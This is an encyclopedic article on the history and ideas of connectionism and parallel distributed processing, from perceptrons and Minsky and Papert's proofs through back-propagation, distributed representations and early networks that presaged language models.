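# Deep learning as a continuation of connectionism and parallel distributed processing

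## Background: neural networks, symbolic AI and the 1986 volumes

Deep learning, the basis of current artificial intelligence (AI), trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. It belongs to connectionism, the approach that explains or builds intelligence with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. Parallel distributed processing, or PDP, is the form of connectionism that the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues set out in two volumes in 1986. The volumes were about the human mind. Hinton and others later used networks of the same general kind to build systems that recognise images and produce language.

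One question about this lineage is how much of today's systems came from the ideas of 1986 and how much came from elsewhere. Another is whether those ideas were right. The answer may differ for machines and brains, since a network can work very well as a machine and still be a poor account of how people think.

### A small network

A unit is a simple element that loosely resembles a neuron. It has an activation, a number that expresses how active it is, often between 0 and 1. Each connection between two units has a weight, which is the strength of the connection: a positive weight excites the receiving unit and a negative weight inhibits it. Thomas and McClelland, in *Connectionist Models of Cognition*, write the calculation that each unit carries out in two steps:

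netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ

aᵢ = F(netᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the activation of a sending unit j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to i. Unit i adds up its weighted inputs to get its net input, which the function F turns into an activation. In the simplest case F is a threshold, and the unit is on (1) if the net input exceeds a fixed value and off (0) otherwise.

Units usually form layers. Input units receive their activations from outside the network, and output units produce its response. Hidden units lie in between and exchange signals only with other units.

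*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), a chapter of the first PDP volume, gives the example of a network that computes exclusive-or with one hidden unit. Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Both inputs connect to the hidden unit and to the output unit with weights of +1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5 and connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

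| Inputs | Net input to hidden unit | Hidden unit | Net input to output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | 0 | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 0 | 1 | off | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off |

The hidden unit detects when both inputs are on, and its negative weight then cancels their effect. A person picked the weights in this example. In a connectionist network, learning means changing the weights until the outputs are correct.

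### A rule for the past tense

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. Rogers and McClelland (2014), in *Parallel Distributed Processing at 25*, illustrate it with the English past tense. A program retrieves a verb's sounds, attaches the "-ed" ending, and adjusts the ending's sound to fit the verb's last sound (a "t" sound in "walked", a "d" sound in "begged"). The rule requires only that the word be a verb, so it also works on verbs that nobody has used before. Much of the attraction was that a few such rules can yield an unlimited number of correct forms. From the late 1950s through the 1970s, most cognitive psychologists thought of the mind in this way, as a program whose steps they could study without knowing anything about the brain that ran it.

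The regular past-tense rule gives "goed" for "go". Symbolic theorists usually dealt with this by adding a separate memory for exceptions. Rogers and McClelland object that English has no clear line between regular verbs and exceptions. "Kept" and "said" change the vowel but also take the regular ending, while "hit" and "cut" do not change but already end in a "t" sound, as many regular past tenses do. Rogers and McClelland prefer a single system that learns all degrees of regularity. McClelland helped found the connectionist side of this dispute, and his summary of what symbolic theories could not do is an argument for that side.

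### The perceptron and what Minsky and Papert proved

Neural networks are older than symbolic AI. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of threshold units and analysed their behaviour in terms of logical operations. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that changes at the synapses, the junctions between neurons, might underlie learning. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt produced the perceptron, a network with a learning rule. He ran it on a five-ton computer, and after 50 trials it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right, according to a history of the PDP group by the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for federally funded research.

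*Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, a chapter of a Stanford manual for students of these models, describes the rule. If the output unit comes on when it should be off, the rule raises the unit's threshold by 1 and lowers the weight from every input that was on by 1. If the unit stays off when it should be on, the rule does the reverse. If the answer was right, it changes nothing. A theorem guarantees that this procedure will find a correct set of weights whenever one exists.

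That left open which tasks have a correct set of weights at all. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took this up. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, treated the perceptron as the simplest learning machine, a specimen on which to study parallel computation in general.

Exclusive-or is the smallest task that defeats a single layer of weights. Suppose that the two inputs connect straight to the output unit with weights w₁ and w₂, and that the output unit has threshold θ. The four cases then require:

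- both inputs off, output off: 0 < θ
- only the first on, output on: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, output on: w₂ > θ
- both on, output off: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is larger than θ, so the last inequality is impossible. Geometrically, a perceptron can only separate "yes" from "no" with one straight line. If the four input patterns are the corners of a square, the two "yes" corners for exclusive-or are diagonally opposite, so no such line exists.

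The mathematics in the book goes well beyond the point where popular accounts often stop. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) had published central theorems two years before the book. Minsky and Papert's perceptron takes a picture made of points as its input. Any number of fixed detectors sit between the picture and the output unit, and each detector depends on at most k points. The output unit adds up the detectors' weighted responses and compares the sum with a threshold. The order of a task is the smallest k that suffices for it.

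Exclusive-or has order 2. One detector that looks at both points is enough, and the hidden unit in the small network above is such a detector. Some tasks that sound hard also have a low order. A perceptron can decide whether a figure is convex using only detectors that each look at two points and their midpoint. A detector responds when the two points belong to the figure and the midpoint does not, and the figure is convex if no detector responds.

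Parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd, is at the other extreme, because at least one detector has to cover the entire picture. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so one can average the weights over all rearrangements of the points without changing any answer. The weighted sum then becomes a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of active points. For parity, this polynomial must switch between positive and non-positive each time the number goes up by one, from zero to the full size of the picture. A polynomial of degree k can do that at most k times, so k must equal the number of points. Minsky and Papert also showed that no fixed k is enough to decide whether a figure is all in one piece for pictures of every size.

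These theorems about networks with one layer of adjustable weights remain true, but they do not show that networks with trainable hidden units must fail. As Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged, Minsky and Papert had pointed out that a large enough hidden layer can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. In 1969, however, nobody had a comparably powerful rule for learning the weights of hidden units, and the Stanford manual reports that Minsky and Papert believed no general procedure could be found. They were too pessimistic, at least for practical purposes.

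### The lean years

Many readers took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural networks were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) wrote that it had demonstrated much less. He admitted to some hostility in the work, and to annoyance that money and effort were going into what he thought were misguided practical applications of networks. But he also pointed out that more than half of the book reports things perceptrons can do, and he blamed its reception on a habit in AI of judging every mechanism as good or bad for everything.

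It is hard to say how much damage the book did. According to an Open University account of the period, US government cuts in the early 1970s hit almost every branch of AI that depended on government money, so perceptrons were hardly a special case. Mikel Olazaran argues in *Social Studies of Science* that people came to see the book as fatal to neural networks because symbolic AI was rising as an institution, with its own funding and authority. He supports this by noting that people rewrote the official history of the debate when neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

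Some researchers continued to work on neural networks regardless. Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen studied networks in which units compete with each other. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used the mathematics of magnetic materials to build a network that recalls a stored memory by settling into a state of low energy. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) credits Hopfield with reviving a subject that AI researchers had largely abandoned.

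### San Diego and 1986

The PDP group formed at the University of California, San Diego. Rumelhart, a mathematical psychologist, wanted explicit computational models of human thought. He had worked with symbolic models in the early 1970s and found them unsatisfactory. McClelland, an experimentalist who arrived in 1974, wanted to explain the effects of context on perception. For example, people identify a letter more accurately inside a familiar word than on its own. This is hard to explain if the mind must finish identifying the letters before it considers the word, because the word then comes too late to help.

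Hinton came in 1978 as a visiting scholar with a doctorate in AI. He was interested in how networks learn and hoped to find out how the brain does it. He returned for six months in 1982, when the three of them planned the book. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, came to some of the group's meetings. Hinton was going to be the third editor, but he withdrew because he had decided that Boltzmann machines, a different kind of network, were the future. He told the Golden Goose Award's organizers that this "was a big mistake".

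*The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, the opening chapter of the 1986 volumes, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, asks what makes people smarter than machines. It argues that although people are neither quicker nor more precise, the brain's architecture is better suited to tasks that require considering many ambiguous pieces of information at once. McClelland gives the example of reaching from his keyboard for a small knob to the left of a coffee mug, when his hand ended up grasping it upside down. The position of the knob, the mug, the terminal and the joints of his arm all constrained the movement, and none determined it alone.

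The volumes also contained back-propagation, a learning rule for hidden units that works out how each weight contributed to an error and changes the weight to reduce that error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in *Nature* too, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). A network could now learn exclusive-or, though by Papert's count it needed 2,232 presentations of the four patterns. He left readers to decide whether to be impressed that it learned or to notice how slowly. His more serious objection, a fair one in 1988, was that every demonstration so far was of toy size and nobody had given a theoretical reason to expect the same performance on realistic problems.

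Two rival programmes from the same years both built minds out of distinct parts. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky wanted to explain how a mind could arise from many small processes that are not themselves intelligent, grouped into what he called agencies, which each do one kind of mental work. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to build robots that could move around in ordinary surroundings. His subsumption architecture, also from 1986, consists of layers of behaviour that each link sensing to action, and higher layers can override lower ones. Papert's sympathies were closer to Minsky's. He didn't expect either rules or networks to win outright, and thought that AI had more to learn from the differences between kinds of knowing than from a search for one mechanism behind them all.

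### From 1986 to 2026

Hinton recalls that the inventors of back-propagation thought it "would solve everything", but for some twenty years it did not. Psychologists used it widely in models of reading, memory and child development, but the computers of the 1980s were too slow for large networks and the data sets were too small. The error signal also tends to shrink at each layer as it travels back from the output, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Typical networks therefore had only three layers, including input and output. Thomas and McClelland attribute the later success of deeper networks to a combination of changes to the units and the training procedure, large data sets, and an increase in computing power of perhaps a million times since the early 1990s.

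The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students used back-propagation to train a large network on graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel, and entered it in a contest to classify photographs. By Hinton's recollection, it got about 15 percent wrong, compared with 25 percent for other systems. Papert's worry about scale was wrong, at least for this task, because back-propagation worked much better with a large network on a large problem than it ever had on small problems. Within a few years, networks with tens or hundreds of layers dominated image and speech recognition.

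In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in which each position in a text draws information from other positions. A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of writing. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made such models familiar to the public. By late 2026 language models were settling famous open problems in mathematics. That November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Golden reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He had worked out the proof with Claude, a language model made by his employer, Anthropic. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day the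 Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

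## What the PDP programme claimed

The PDP group began with facts about people that the symbolic theories of the 1970s handled badly. For example, people recognise letters more easily inside words. This and other context effects troubled theories that divided processing into separate, successive stages. Rogers and McClelland illustrate another context effect with two sentences. In "The birdwatcher saw the bird with binoculars", readers assume that the birdwatcher looked through the binoculars. In "The bird saw the birdwatcher with binoculars", they assume that the birdwatcher was carrying them. Both sentences have the same kinds of words in the same order, so readers must be using what they know about birds to work out the grammatical structure. In a stage theory, they would work out the structure before using that knowledge.

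McClelland and colleagues print a word with ink blots over its letters, so that each letter on its own could be one of several. People read the word without trouble, even though the identity of each letter depends on the others and none is certain at the start. McClelland and colleagues propose that the visual system keeps all the possibilities open until one combination fits. Something similar happens with general knowledge. Most people have no ready-made expectations for a child's birthday party in a restaurant, but they can combine what they know about parties and restaurants to guess that nobody will play pin-the-tail-on-the-donkey.

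Evidence from brain damage also motivated the PDP programme. Some patients lose mainly one ability, such as reading regular words aloud or recalling facts about animals, which suggests that the brain has a separate module for it. But they rarely lose the ability completely, and they tend to do better on familiar items, a pattern psychologists call graceful degradation. Rogers and McClelland concede that a modular theory easily explains why damage affects several abilities at once, since an injury can hit several modules. It is harder to explain why a damaged module that applies a rule still works for some items and not for others.

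Children also seem to learn too gradually to be acquiring rules that they either have or lack. They take about a year to extend English inflections to all the contexts that need them. A child asked which side of a balance scale will go down may use an advanced rule one day and go back to a simpler one the next. Children do have stable periods between changes, so the older stage theories had some basis, but the changes are less abrupt than the discovery of a rule would suggest.

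### Seven tenets

Rogers and McClelland list seven tenets that guided the programme from its beginning:

1. All mental processing consists of activation that spreads between units through weighted connections.
2. Whatever a person perceives or thinks of at a given moment is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This covers colours and words as well as grammatical structures and plans for action.
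3. Processing runs in both directions. If one unit influences another, the second usually influences the first, directly or through other units.
4. Knowledge is in the weights, and there is no separate store of facts for the system to consult.
5. Learning and long-term memory are changes to the weights. An experience leaves no copy of itself behind, so remembering it means partly rebuilding it.
6. Processing, learning and representation are all graded and variable, and the same input can have different results on different occasions.
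7. What a network learns depends on the statistics of its environment.

The idea that knowledge is in the weights is probably the hardest to picture, because a computer keeps each item at an address. McClelland and colleagues illustrate it with four units for the sight of an object and four for its smell, each with an activation of +1 or −1. To link the sight of a rose to its smell, they set each weight to a quarter of the product of the activations of the two units it connects, or ±0.25. The sight pattern then reproduces the smell pattern exactly. If one sight unit has an activation of 0 instead, every smell unit still gets the right sign, at three quarters of its strength. The weights for the sight and smell of a steak can be added to the same 16 connections, and both associations still work, though no single connection holds either one. With both stored, recall is exact only when the two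 sight patterns are uncorrelated. Other cases need better learning rules, of which back-propagation became the best known.

Jeff Elman's 1990 network shows how much the statistics of the environment can contribute to learning. It received a simple story one letter at a time and learned to predict the next letter. Although it had no list of words, its errors tended to be high where a new word began and low inside words, so they marked the word boundaries.

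Elman's network also breaks some of the tenets, since it processes each input in a single pass and without any randomness. Such departures were normal. Rogers and McClelland say that not every researcher in the field accepts all seven tenets, and that even those who do build simplified models, leaving out details that don't matter for the model's purpose. They admit that it can then be hard to tell whether a model fails because of its principles or its simplifications. Simplifying in this way is reasonable, but it makes the tenets difficult to test as a set.

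### Local and distributed representation

A local representation uses one unit for each item, while a distributed representation uses a pattern over many units, each of which helps represent many items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, grant that local representations are easier to understand, because the network's structure matches that of the knowledge, but argue that distributed ones make better use of a network of simple units.

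In a local code, each item has its own unit, so eight units can represent eight items. If each item is instead a pattern with four units on and four off, the same eight units can represent 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 items. Suppose that "dog" turns on units 1, 2, 3 and 4, and that each of these connects with a weight of 0.25 to an output unit that stands for "may bite". The output for "dog" is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If "wolf" turns on units 1, 2, 3 and 5, its output is 0.75, even though the network has learned nothing about wolves, because three of its units connect to the output unit. With a local code the output would be 0, because the unit for "wolf" would have no connection to the output unit.

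Damage also affects a distributed code differently from a local one. If unit 4 fails, the output for "dog" falls from 1 to 0.75. In a local code, losing the "dog" unit would eliminate the response, and losing any other unit would not affect it.

The overlap that helps with wolves can also do harm. Of the 69 other patterns, 16 share three units with "dog", 36 share two and 16 share one, so what the network learns about dogs affects all but one of them. This is useful if similar things have similar patterns, but if the items are unrelated it causes interference, in which one stored or active item disturbs another that uses the same units or weights. Hinton and colleagues point out that one can choose patterns that do not interfere at all, but the network then stops generalising.

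When two items are active at once, it is also hard to tell which two they are. If "dog" is on together with the item on units 5, 6, 7 and 8, all eight units are on, and 35 different pairs of items would produce the same state. In a local code, two active units would mean two items. Hinton and colleagues deal with this by giving each role its own group of units. To represent that chimpanzees like onions, they put the pattern for chimpanzees in the group for the one who does the liking and the pattern for onions in the group for the thing liked.

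Hinton and colleagues use the same fact to show how generalisation can correct itself. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too, then lower that estimate on learning that gibbons and orangutans do not. A network does the same if all apes share one part of their pattern and differ in the rest. Learning the first fact changes the weights from both parts. Learning the later facts undoes the change to the weights from the shared part, so the liking for onions stays associated with the part peculiar to chimpanzees. This depends on having suitable patterns, and Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that finding them is a difficult problem, which they leave to learning.

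New concepts are a problem for local codes in a brain-like network because each one needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. In a network of a million units, each with random connections to 10,000 others, the chance that even one unit connects to a given set of six is about one in a million. A distributed network only has to adjust existing weights until a new pattern becomes stable. Combinations of concepts are a related problem. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether anyone has a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen, and if so, whether the brain set it aside in advance.

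Local networks can also generalise, so the contrast with distributed networks is not sharp. One of McClelland's models has a unit for each of 27 members of two invented gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, connected to units for properties such as age and education. Activating the "Jets" unit activates the units for the properties of a typical Jet, who is single, in his twenties and left education after junior high school, although no Jet has all the typical properties. Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that a local network in which activation spreads to similar items is hard to distinguish from a distributed one.

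### Memory and damage

A person can usually name someone from a description such as "an actor, intelligent, a politician", even if part of it is wrong. A conventional computer has to search for the item that fits best. In a distributed network, the description turns on part of a pattern and the connections fill in the rest. The same process makes memory less reliable, because the network may produce a pattern that blends several past experiences. Hinton and colleagues see no sharp line between remembering and plausible reconstruction in these networks, and they think the same is true of people.

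PDP researchers tested the effects of damage on a network that learned 20 three-letter words. It had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. Each word's meaning was a random set of features. After long training, the network got 99.9 percent of answers right. When the researchers removed one intermediate unit, the network made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, spread over several words. With a local code that used one intermediate unit per word, the same damage would have made the network fail every test of one word, or about 500 tests in 10,000.

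In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced the exact meaning of a different word. Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may see "peach" and say "apricot". The network's features of meaning excite and inhibit each other, which can pull a slightly wrong pattern into the nearest learned one. The result shows that damage can produce such errors without a separate fault for each word. It is weak evidence about patients, because the network had only 20 words and their meanings were arbitrary.

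A second test added random noise to the weights, which cut the score from 99.3 to 64.3 percent. When retrained, the network recovered much faster than it had first learned. Words left out of the retraining also improved, because each weight serves many words, so repairing it for some helps the others. Hinton and colleagues regard this recovery as a signature of distributed representation, since a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

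### Coarse coding

Suppose a network has to register the position of a dot on a surface. One group of units could code its horizontal position and another its vertical position. But two dots would then turn on two units in each group, and nothing would indicate which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one. A local code avoids this binding problem by dividing the surface into small squares with one unit each, but it needs many units. A hundred units give a ten-by-ten grid, which distinguishes only ten positions along each axis. In a space with k dimensions, accuracy grows only as the kth root of the number of units.

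Coarse coding gives each unit a large zone that overlaps with many others. A dot turns on every unit whose zone contains it, and the combination of active units fixes its position. To measure the accuracy, Hinton and colleagues move the dot along a straight line and count how often the pattern changes, which happens whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre is within one radius r of it. These centres lie in a tube around the line, and the cross-section of the tube grows as r to the power k − 1. With n units, therefore:

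accuracy ∝ n × rᵏ⁻¹

Bigger zones make the code more accurate because, although each active unit narrows down the position less, many more units are active. Accuracy is proportional to the zone's radius raised to the power of one less than the number of dimensions. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, including its position and direction, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

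With this method, the network cannot distinguish several dots that fall into the same zones, so the zones should be about as wide as the usual distance between dots. Neighbouring positions also turn on similar sets of units and so have similar effects. This suits vision, where a small shift rarely calls for a very different response, but it suits spelling much less well, because changing one letter can completely change a word's meaning.

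### How a network settles

Five years before the 1986 volumes, McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) presented a detailed model of processing in both directions in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*. They wanted to explain why people identify letters better inside words. Their network has units for visual features such as strokes, units for each letter in each of four positions, and units for 1,179 four-letter words. Compatible units excite each other, such as those for a first-position T and the word "take". The word units inhibit each other because only one word can be in a given place.

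The model runs in small time steps. At each step a unit works out its net input from the units that are active, and then updates its activation a:

new a = a − 0.07 (a − r) + effect of net input

Here r is the unit's resting level, which is slightly higher for common words than for rare ones. The middle term pulls the activation back towards r. The effect of the net input is net × (1 − a) if the net input is positive and net × (a + 0.2) if it is negative. The first factor shrinks as the activation approaches 1 and the second shrinks as it approaches −0.2, which keeps the activation between those limits.

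In one run the network receives the word WORK with the last letter partly hidden, so that it could be K or R. At first the units for K and R in the fourth position rise together. "Work" is the only word that fits all the visible features, so its unit gains on the other word units and sends excitation back to its letters. By about the fourth step K is pulling ahead of R. The stronger K then supports "work" further, and "work" suppresses "word", which had also begun to rise. Eventually the activations of "work" and K level off near 0.8. The network has reached a stable state, which PDP researchers call an attractor, without any single unit making the decision.

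McClelland and Rumelhart compared the model with an experiment from 1973. People briefly saw a word such as READ, or a single letter among number signs, followed by a pattern that masked it. They then chose between two letters. When they had seen a word, either letter would have completed a real word, so knowing English did not help them guess. They chose correctly 80 percent of the time for words and 65 percent for single letters, and the model scored 81 and 66 percent. This close match came partly from tuning, since McClelland and Rumelhart had searched for settings that would fit several experiments at once and had adjusted the display time to match the average score. With a dim display and no patterned mask, people did only 5 percentage points better on words, while the model did 10 points better. In 1989 the psychologist Dominic Massaro pointed out that the model also missed some results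 that simpler models fitted easily.

People also see letters better in a pronounceable non-word such as MAVE. The model reproduces this effect without rules about which letters can go together, although knowledge of such rules is the obvious explanation for it in people. MAVE partly activates 16 real words, among them "have", "gave" and "save", and these strengthen the letters they share with it. Rumelhart and McClelland later made the same kind of argument about the past tense, with a network that adds "-ed" to new verbs without containing the rule.

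The model illustrates only part of what the 1986 volumes proposed. It supports the claim that interacting units can jointly produce an answer. It does not test distributed representation or learning, because it uses one unit per word, which is a local representation, and its designers chose the weights by hand.

### What the authors thought about the brain

McClelland and colleagues wrote that their models' resemblance to the brain was part of their appeal, but not the main part. As cognitive scientists, they wanted working explanations of how people perceive, remember and learn. McClelland and Rumelhart had already said that the units of their reading model need not correspond to neurons, but that simple neural circuits should be capable of the same kind of processing.

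The PDP programme used the brain as a source of ideas and as a constraint. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, note that a Cray supercomputer could do about 100 million multiplications per second and still showed no natural intelligence, while the brain is intelligent despite its slow and noisy parts. They concluded that the brain must carry out a very large number of operations at once. A theory is therefore implausible if it needs more than about one sequential step per millisecond, or if it stores more separate events than the brain has synapses. These limits exclude some theories, but many kinds of parallel system would satisfy them.

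The psychologist Donald Broadbent objected that it makes no difference to psychology whether memory is distributed, because that is a question about the physical machinery. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that their models describe how the mind represents information and what procedures it uses. These representations and procedures affect how long a task takes and what errors people make, both of which psychologists measure.

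Other colleagues suggested that PDP models were like the low-level code into which a computer translates a program, so psychologists could keep working with the simpler program. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two match exactly only when someone wrote the program first and then translated it, and nobody did that for the brain. They instead compared symbolic theories to Newton's mechanics, a very good approximation that fails in some cases where quantum theory does not. Hinton and colleagues were more conciliatory. They called distributed representations a way of implementing symbolic schemes in parallel networks, but added that these representations bring new abilities, such as automatic generalisation, which the symbolic descriptions may fail to capture.

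The PDP researchers also accepted that different parts of the brain do different things. They argued that a network with distributed representations still needs separate modules for very different kinds of content, such as mental images and sentence structure, and that patterns are spread out only within each module. They described these representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

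## The case that deep learning continues the programme

Hinton and colleagues had left the choice of patterns for a distributed representation to learning, and back-propagation can find suitable ones. The argument for continuity starts with this 1986 method, because today's networks still use it to learn their own representations.

### How back-propagation works

In its simplest form, the method applies to networks in which signals travel only forwards, from the input units through any number of hidden layers to the output units. In the networks of Rumelhart and colleagues, each unit j turns its net input xⱼ into an activation yⱼ between 0 and 1:

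yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

This is a smooth version of the perceptron's threshold, where wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j. With a sharp threshold, a small change to a weight usually doesn't affect the output, so nothing indicates whether the change was in the right direction.

The error E compares each output yⱼ with the desired output dⱼ:

E = ½ Σⱼ (yⱼ − dⱼ)²

For every weight, the method then works out ∂E/∂w, the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. The calculation starts at the output and runs backwards:

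1. The effect of an output unit's activation on the error is ∂E/∂yⱼ = yⱼ − dⱼ.
2. The effect of the unit's total input is ∂E/∂xⱼ = ∂E/∂yⱼ × yⱼ(1 − yⱼ), where yⱼ(1 − yⱼ) is the slope of the smooth curve.
3. The effect of a weight into the unit is ∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = ∂E/∂xⱼ × yᵢ.
4. A hidden unit i affects the error through every unit it connects to, so ∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ ∂E/∂xⱼ × wⱼᵢ.

The perceptron rule had nothing like the fourth step, which gives each hidden unit a share of the error although nobody has specified what that unit should do. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat for each earlier layer. Finally, every weight changes in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount that depends on the learning rate ε:

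Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Take a chain of one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit, all linear, which means that a unit's activation equals its total input and the slope in step 2 is 1. Both weights are 0.5, the input is 1, the target is 1 and the learning rate is 1. The hidden activation is 0.5 and the output is 0.25. Going backwards:

- effect of the output on the error: 0.25 − 1 = −0.75
- effect of the second weight: −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375
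- effect of the hidden activation: −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375
- effect of the first weight: −0.375 × 1 = −0.375

Both weights therefore rise by 0.375, to 0.875. The new output is 0.875 × 0.875, or about 0.77, and the error falls from 0.28 to 0.03. A second update at the same rate would overshoot, raising the output to about 1.17, so in practice people use much smaller learning rates.

Hinton (1986) notes in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* that the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each weight, which would be infeasible for a network with billions of them.

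One of the first demonstrations was a network that detected whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, it had learned a solution that nobody had designed, using two hidden units. In each unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal and opposite, so the inputs from a symmetrical row cancelled out. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a binary number, so each of the eight possible half-rows gave a different sum that only its mirror image could cancel.

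Because the method only makes changes that reduce the error, it can get stuck where every small change would increase the error, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues rarely saw this happen, except in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections let those networks avoid getting stuck. In Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, Hinton complains that critics assumed for years that networks would get trapped and never checked. He also thinks that Minsky and Papert wanted a procedure guaranteed to find the answer. Nobody ever found such a procedure for networks with hidden units, only a method that finds fairly good answers.

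### The family tree network

In his own 1986 paper, Hinton examined whether a network could choose sensible patterns for concepts by itself. He drew up two family trees with identical structures, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The trees contain 104 facts, expressed through 12 relationships such as "father" and "aunt". The network receives a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has-aunt", and has to turn on the output unit for the correct person, or both units if there are two correct answers.

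The network has five layers. The input layer has 24 units for people and 12 for relationships, with one unit on in each group. Each group connects to its own set of 6 hidden units. Both sets connect to a central layer of 12 units, which connects to a layer of 6, which connects to 24 output units, one for each person. The input is a local code, so Colin's input is no more similar to one person's than to another's. But information about 24 people then has to pass through 6 hidden units, so the network cannot set aside one for each person.

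Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and tested it on the other four. In two runs from different random starting weights, the network got all four right in one and three in the other. Direct associations between people could not have produced these answers, because the first person in each test fact had never appeared with the correct answer during training.

The hidden units learned to encode facts about the families that were only implicit in the examples. Of the six units for the first person, one mainly separated English from Italian people. Another encoded the person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and another encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had similar patterns, and learning about one family helped with the other. As a result,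 the network's answers also slightly activated the person in the corresponding position in the wrong family. Hinton was surprised at first that none of the six units encoded sex, but that information was unnecessary because each of the 12 relationship words already determines whether the answer is a man or a woman.

A unit for generation is useful because many facts depend on it. In these conventional families, a husband belongs to the same generation as his wife. If the network represents Jane as old, it can infer that her husband is old, whoever he is. Hinton calls this a micro-inference. The 1986 volumes had demonstrated this kind of generalisation with dogs and wolves or chimpanzees and gorillas, but here the network learned the patterns itself.

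Four test questions are too few to measure how well the network generalises, and the invented families were far more regular than most knowledge. The features in the hidden units are stronger evidence. Hinton admitted that he knew of no general theory of how a learner should generalise from examples, so he could only show that the results were sensible in particular cases.

### From three-word facts to language models

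"Colin has-aunt" followed by a name is a kind of three-word sentence, and Hinton now describes the network as a small language model. According to the abstract on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he told his audience in June 2025 that a tiny language model from 1985 had united two theories of meaning, one that a word's meaning is a set of features and another that it lies in the word's relations to other words. The network learned features for each word by trying to predict the next one, and today's large language models "can be seen as descendants of this tiny model".

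In 1986 Hinton called the task completing a proposition. "Language model" is a later description but a fair one, because he had already compared the input units to words, which stand for concepts but whose form reveals little about what those concepts have in common. He added that the comparison was too simple, since a word like "bank" is ambiguous and a network would need the meaning of the whole phrase to interpret it.

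The family tree network could handle only facts of a fixed length. Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in a continuous stream. It had 150 context units that held a copy of the 150 hidden activations from the previous step, so the hidden units responded to the current word together with a trace of the earlier ones. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words. Elman joined these into a stream of 27,354 words without breaks and trained the network on six passes through it.

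Nobody can predict the next word with certainty, so Elman compared the network's outputs with how often each word followed in the same context. The typical error was 0.053, which means the network had come close to learning the probabilities. Modern language models also produce a probability for each possible continuation.

To find out how the network did this, Elman averaged the hidden pattern for each word over all its occurrences and grouped the words by similarity. Nouns separated from verbs, and the verbs divided into those that need an object, those that take none and those that can do either. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided further into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones included groups of breakable and edible things. The network learned these groupings from word order, since the input code for each word was arbitrary.

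The sentences came from templates that used these same classes, so the data already contained them. Elman also passed on a warning from a colleague, Tony Plate, that averaging each word's hidden patterns can make words look more alike than they are. The hidden pattern depends strongly on the preceding words, so words that follow similar words will have similar averages. Elman's result shows that prediction can reveal word classes in a small artificial language, but leaves open whether it would work with real text.

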